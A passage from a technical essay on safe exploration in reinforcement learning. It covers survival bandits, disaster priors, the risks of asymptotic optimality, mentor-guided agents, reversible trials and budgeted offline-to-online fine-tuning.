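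People show the same pattern. In *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018), participants formed stable false beliefs despite long experience, even when the experimenters intervened to prevent it. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias but also makes the learner persist longer with options that really are bad. When an offline learner penalizes thin data, an action that did badly in its first few trials scores low both because its average is low and because its uncertainty margin is wide.

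### When one trial can end the run

The limit of 15 on the reward lost in the trials holds only if the agent can go back to the known action after a bad result. Suppose instead that the new action gives a reward of 0.9 but has a 1 per cent chance, each time, of ending the run with no further reward. The run then ends during the 50 trials about 40 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, the agent sees 50 good results, adopts the action and lasts about another 100 steps on average. Using the new action from the start gives a total reward of about 90, compared with 500 for the known action.

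The new action is worth adopting only if its chance of ending the run is below about 0.13 per cent per step. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 2,300 trials without an accident, more than twice the number of steps in the run. So it is reasonable here for the max-min agent to refuse the action unless it has another source of information.

Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, analysed a gentler case, in which losses end the run only when they use up a starting budget. They proved that no policy can make its average shortfall per round shrink to zero, which ordinary bandit algorithms can do. An agent that doesn't yet know which action is good is more likely to be ruined early than one that does, and early ruin loses nearly the whole run. They concluded that the agent should start with actions that already look good, explore once it has a reserve,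 and then exploit what it has learned.

One such rule explores more when the budget is high and less when it is low. However, *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) reports that such policies explored too little at the start to estimate the risk of ruin when it mattered most.

### Priors that expect disaster

Replacing max-min with the plain average doesn't always stop the agent from being too cautious. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a suitable prior can make AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses this average, follow almost any policy. For any computable policy π, however poor, the prior gives most of its weight to a disaster model that makes ordinary predictions as long as the agent follows π, but predicts a reward of 0 forever after any departure from it. The remaining weight goes to an ordinary mixture of models.

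If the two weights are in the ratio 1 to ε and values lie between 0 and 1, then

$$V(\text{depart}) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \;<\; \varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.1, the disaster model has a weight of 91 per cent and departing from π is worth at most 0.09. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.1. While it does so, both parts of the prior make identical predictions, so no observation can change their weights. In a bandit problem, the agent can get stuck on any arm with a positive average reward. When guessing bits, it can keep being right a third of the time, though random guesses would be right half the time.

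Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, and the result has exceptions. For example, an agent that cares only about its next reward learns to guess bits well, because threats about later rewards can't deter it. The result therefore shows that Bayes' rule doesn't prevent an agent from getting stuck, not that a typical Bayesian agent does get stuck. A designer who deliberately puts disasters into the prior needs another source of exploration, such as the mentors used by the Golden Handcuffs agent.

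### Why guaranteed optimality is dangerous

Forcing the agent to explore until it can no longer be stuck leads to the opposite problem. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in every computable environment, the value of the agent's policy converges to the best value achievable from wherever the agent then is. They also assumed that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent close to the maximum reward forever.

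Cohen and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. They call the latter incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could normally find a way to destroy itself.

To see why, suppose the agent would try a certain plan seven times and never again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has observed but gives the maximum reward forever after the eighth try. The guarantee covers that environment too, so an agent that stops at seven tries violates it. The agent must therefore keep repeating every plan for as long as opportunities recur. If a plan has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, endless repetition makes destruction certain. The "no heaven" assumption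 matters because an agent that already earned nearly the maximum would have no reason to look for more.

The theorem sets no time limit, so destruction might take longer than anyone would run the agent. It also doesn't apply to an agent whose designer can rule out some environments in advance, since that agent needs no guarantee in those environments. But the guarantee has little value, because it doesn't account for any trap the agent has already entered. The regret theorem for the Golden Handcuffs agent has the same limitation. Leike and Hutter had earlier warned that one agent with a weaker form of the guarantee must take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

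Stopping exploration can therefore be the right decision. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 0.5 and another pays 0 until some unknown date, after which it pays 1 forever. The prior gives a 50 per cent chance that this date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the first step is worthwhile, because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If a try at step 100 also pays nothing, the chance that the action will never pay rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so a Bayesian agent gives up on the second action even though it might eventually pay 1 forever.

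### Small reversible trials

The simplest way to relax caution is to try an action on a small scale and undo the result if it goes badly. This is safe if the agent, or someone else, can restore the earlier situation after every possible outcome, and if the losses before then are tolerable. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested what happens when the first condition gradually fails.

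In one of their simulations, a robot arm learned to move objects on a table while the goals moved closer to the edge. An object that fell off was permanently out of reach. Without resets, the share of runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10 to 95 per cent as the goals neared the edge. The share stayed at zero for agents that got a reset after each episode. It also stayed at zero without resets when a shelf within the arm's reach caught the objects, although they fell off the table just as often. The permanent failures therefore happened because the arm could not retrieve the objects, not because the task was difficult.

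Resets also keep small risks from adding up over a whole run. With a reset every 50 steps, a mistake spoils only one episode, and the agent can continue learning.

Algorithms built to recover from mistakes can still get stuck. *Learning to Undo* (2025) reported that rolling back harmful steps cut catastrophic actions by over 99 per cent. But when Shaik and Venkataraman tested this method and several others in a simulation with a trap stronger than the agent's motors, all of them got stuck more often as the trap grew. So before the agent tries an action, the designer has to establish that it can be undone. The agent's own estimate of reversibility may not be good enough. One common detector learns to tell whether a recording is running forwards or backwards, but an object lying still looks the same both ways, whether it is on the table or lost on the floor.

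### Simulation and demonstrations

A simulator makes every trial reversible, because the designer can save and restore its state. The trials are informative only if the simulator reproduces whatever makes the action good or bad. If nobody knows whether the new action yields a reward of 0.2 or 0.9, the programmer has to assume a figure, and the simulated trials will only reproduce it. Simulation works better when the parts are well understood and only their combined effect is uncertain, as with a robot arm that obeys known mechanics.

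A designer can treat success in simulation as limited evidence that an action is safe. Suppose an action has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a serious fault, and the simulator exposes 80 per cent of such faults. If sound actions always pass, an action that passes has about a 2.2 per cent chance of hiding a fault. Repeating the same simulation doesn't reduce that chance further, because a fault that the simulator leaves out will never appear.

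An agent can get real data from demonstrations without taking the risk itself. In the same paper as their theorem, Cohen and colleagues proposed Mentee, an agent that leaves all exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Its prior has finite entropy, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. Its probability of deferring therefore tends to 0, and its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

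Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor and more than three agents with asymptotic guarantees, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

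This approach requires a mentor who explores safely and sometimes takes the useful actions. If the mentor never takes the action whose reward may be 0.9, the demonstrations won't change the range of possible rewards for that action. Mentee can also make fatal mistakes when it acts on its own plan, because its safety guarantee covers only exploration.

### Shrinking the set on a schedule

A designer can also shrink the uncertainty set over time. If the schedule depends on the data, the set shrinks around an action as the agent tries it more often, and the statistical guarantee still holds. But this doesn't reduce the agent's caution about actions it never tries.

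A schedule that reduces caution based only on elapsed time will eventually get the agent to try a new action. Suppose the designer raises the lower end of the action's range from 0.2 by 0.001 at each step. Just after step 300 it passes 0.5, and the agent tries the action. But the agent has learned nothing about the action by waiting, so if the trial can end the run, the schedule has only delayed that risk. Unless useful evidence arrives from elsewhere in the meantime, such a schedule is safe only if the designer could have accepted the trial at the first step.

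It is better to tie the schedule to the losses the designer will accept. Suppose the designer accepts a total reward 2 per cent below what the known action would earn. Over 1,000 steps that allows a loss of 10, enough for 33 trials even if each one loses 0.3. If nobody knows how long the run will last, the allowance can grow by 0.01 a step, enough for one trial every 30 steps. Trials that go well add to the allowance, so the agent explores faster when exploration loses little reward. Each trial must have a known maximum loss, which again excludes actions that can end the run.

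### Fine-tuning an offline policy online

An agent that learned from a fixed dataset often continues to learn after deployment. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies when such an agent should stop being pessimistic, comparing the lower confidence bound with the upper confidence bound. The pessimistic rule does well over short periods if the data cover good actions. But if the best action is rare in the data and the rule doesn't choose it at the first step, it may never choose it, and the loss then grows in proportion to time. The optimistic rule has a worst-case loss that grows only with the square root of time, but it explores heavily at first. It will try an action without data even if only one step remains and the agent can't use what it learns.

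Their algorithm, OTO ("offline to online"), uses a budget to switch between the pessimistic and optimistic rules. Each pessimistic choice adds a fixed amount to the budget, set by a parameter α, and OTO also counts the amounts that future pessimistic choices would add. It makes the optimistic choice only if the budget stays positive after allowing for that choice's worst plausible reward. At α = 0 the algorithm is purely pessimistic, and values between 0.1 and 1 worked best in the experiments.

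In the earlier choice between action A (average 0.5 over 1,000 trials) and action B (0.7 over ten), with α = 0.1 and a 0.01 per cent error rate for the confidence bounds, OTO keeps to A throughout if the run lasts 28 steps or fewer. If the run is longer, it tries B immediately. The same data therefore justify different amounts of caution depending on how long the agent has to benefit from what it learns.

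Sentenac and colleagues proved that OTO comes close to the better of the two rules, measured against either the best action or the policy that collected the data. But the constants are loose. In the example, the guarantee allows the agent to earn about 0.17 less per step than the old policy, which earns about 0.5.

The theory covers bandits, where a bad choice affects only the reward for that step. In a longer task, a trial can leave the agent in a state that the old policy never visited and cannot handle. Before fine-tuning online, the designer should therefore check that the old policy can take over from any state a trial may lead to, and count all the reward lost while getting back against the budget. A budget for small losses gives no protection against a trial from which the agent cannot recover.
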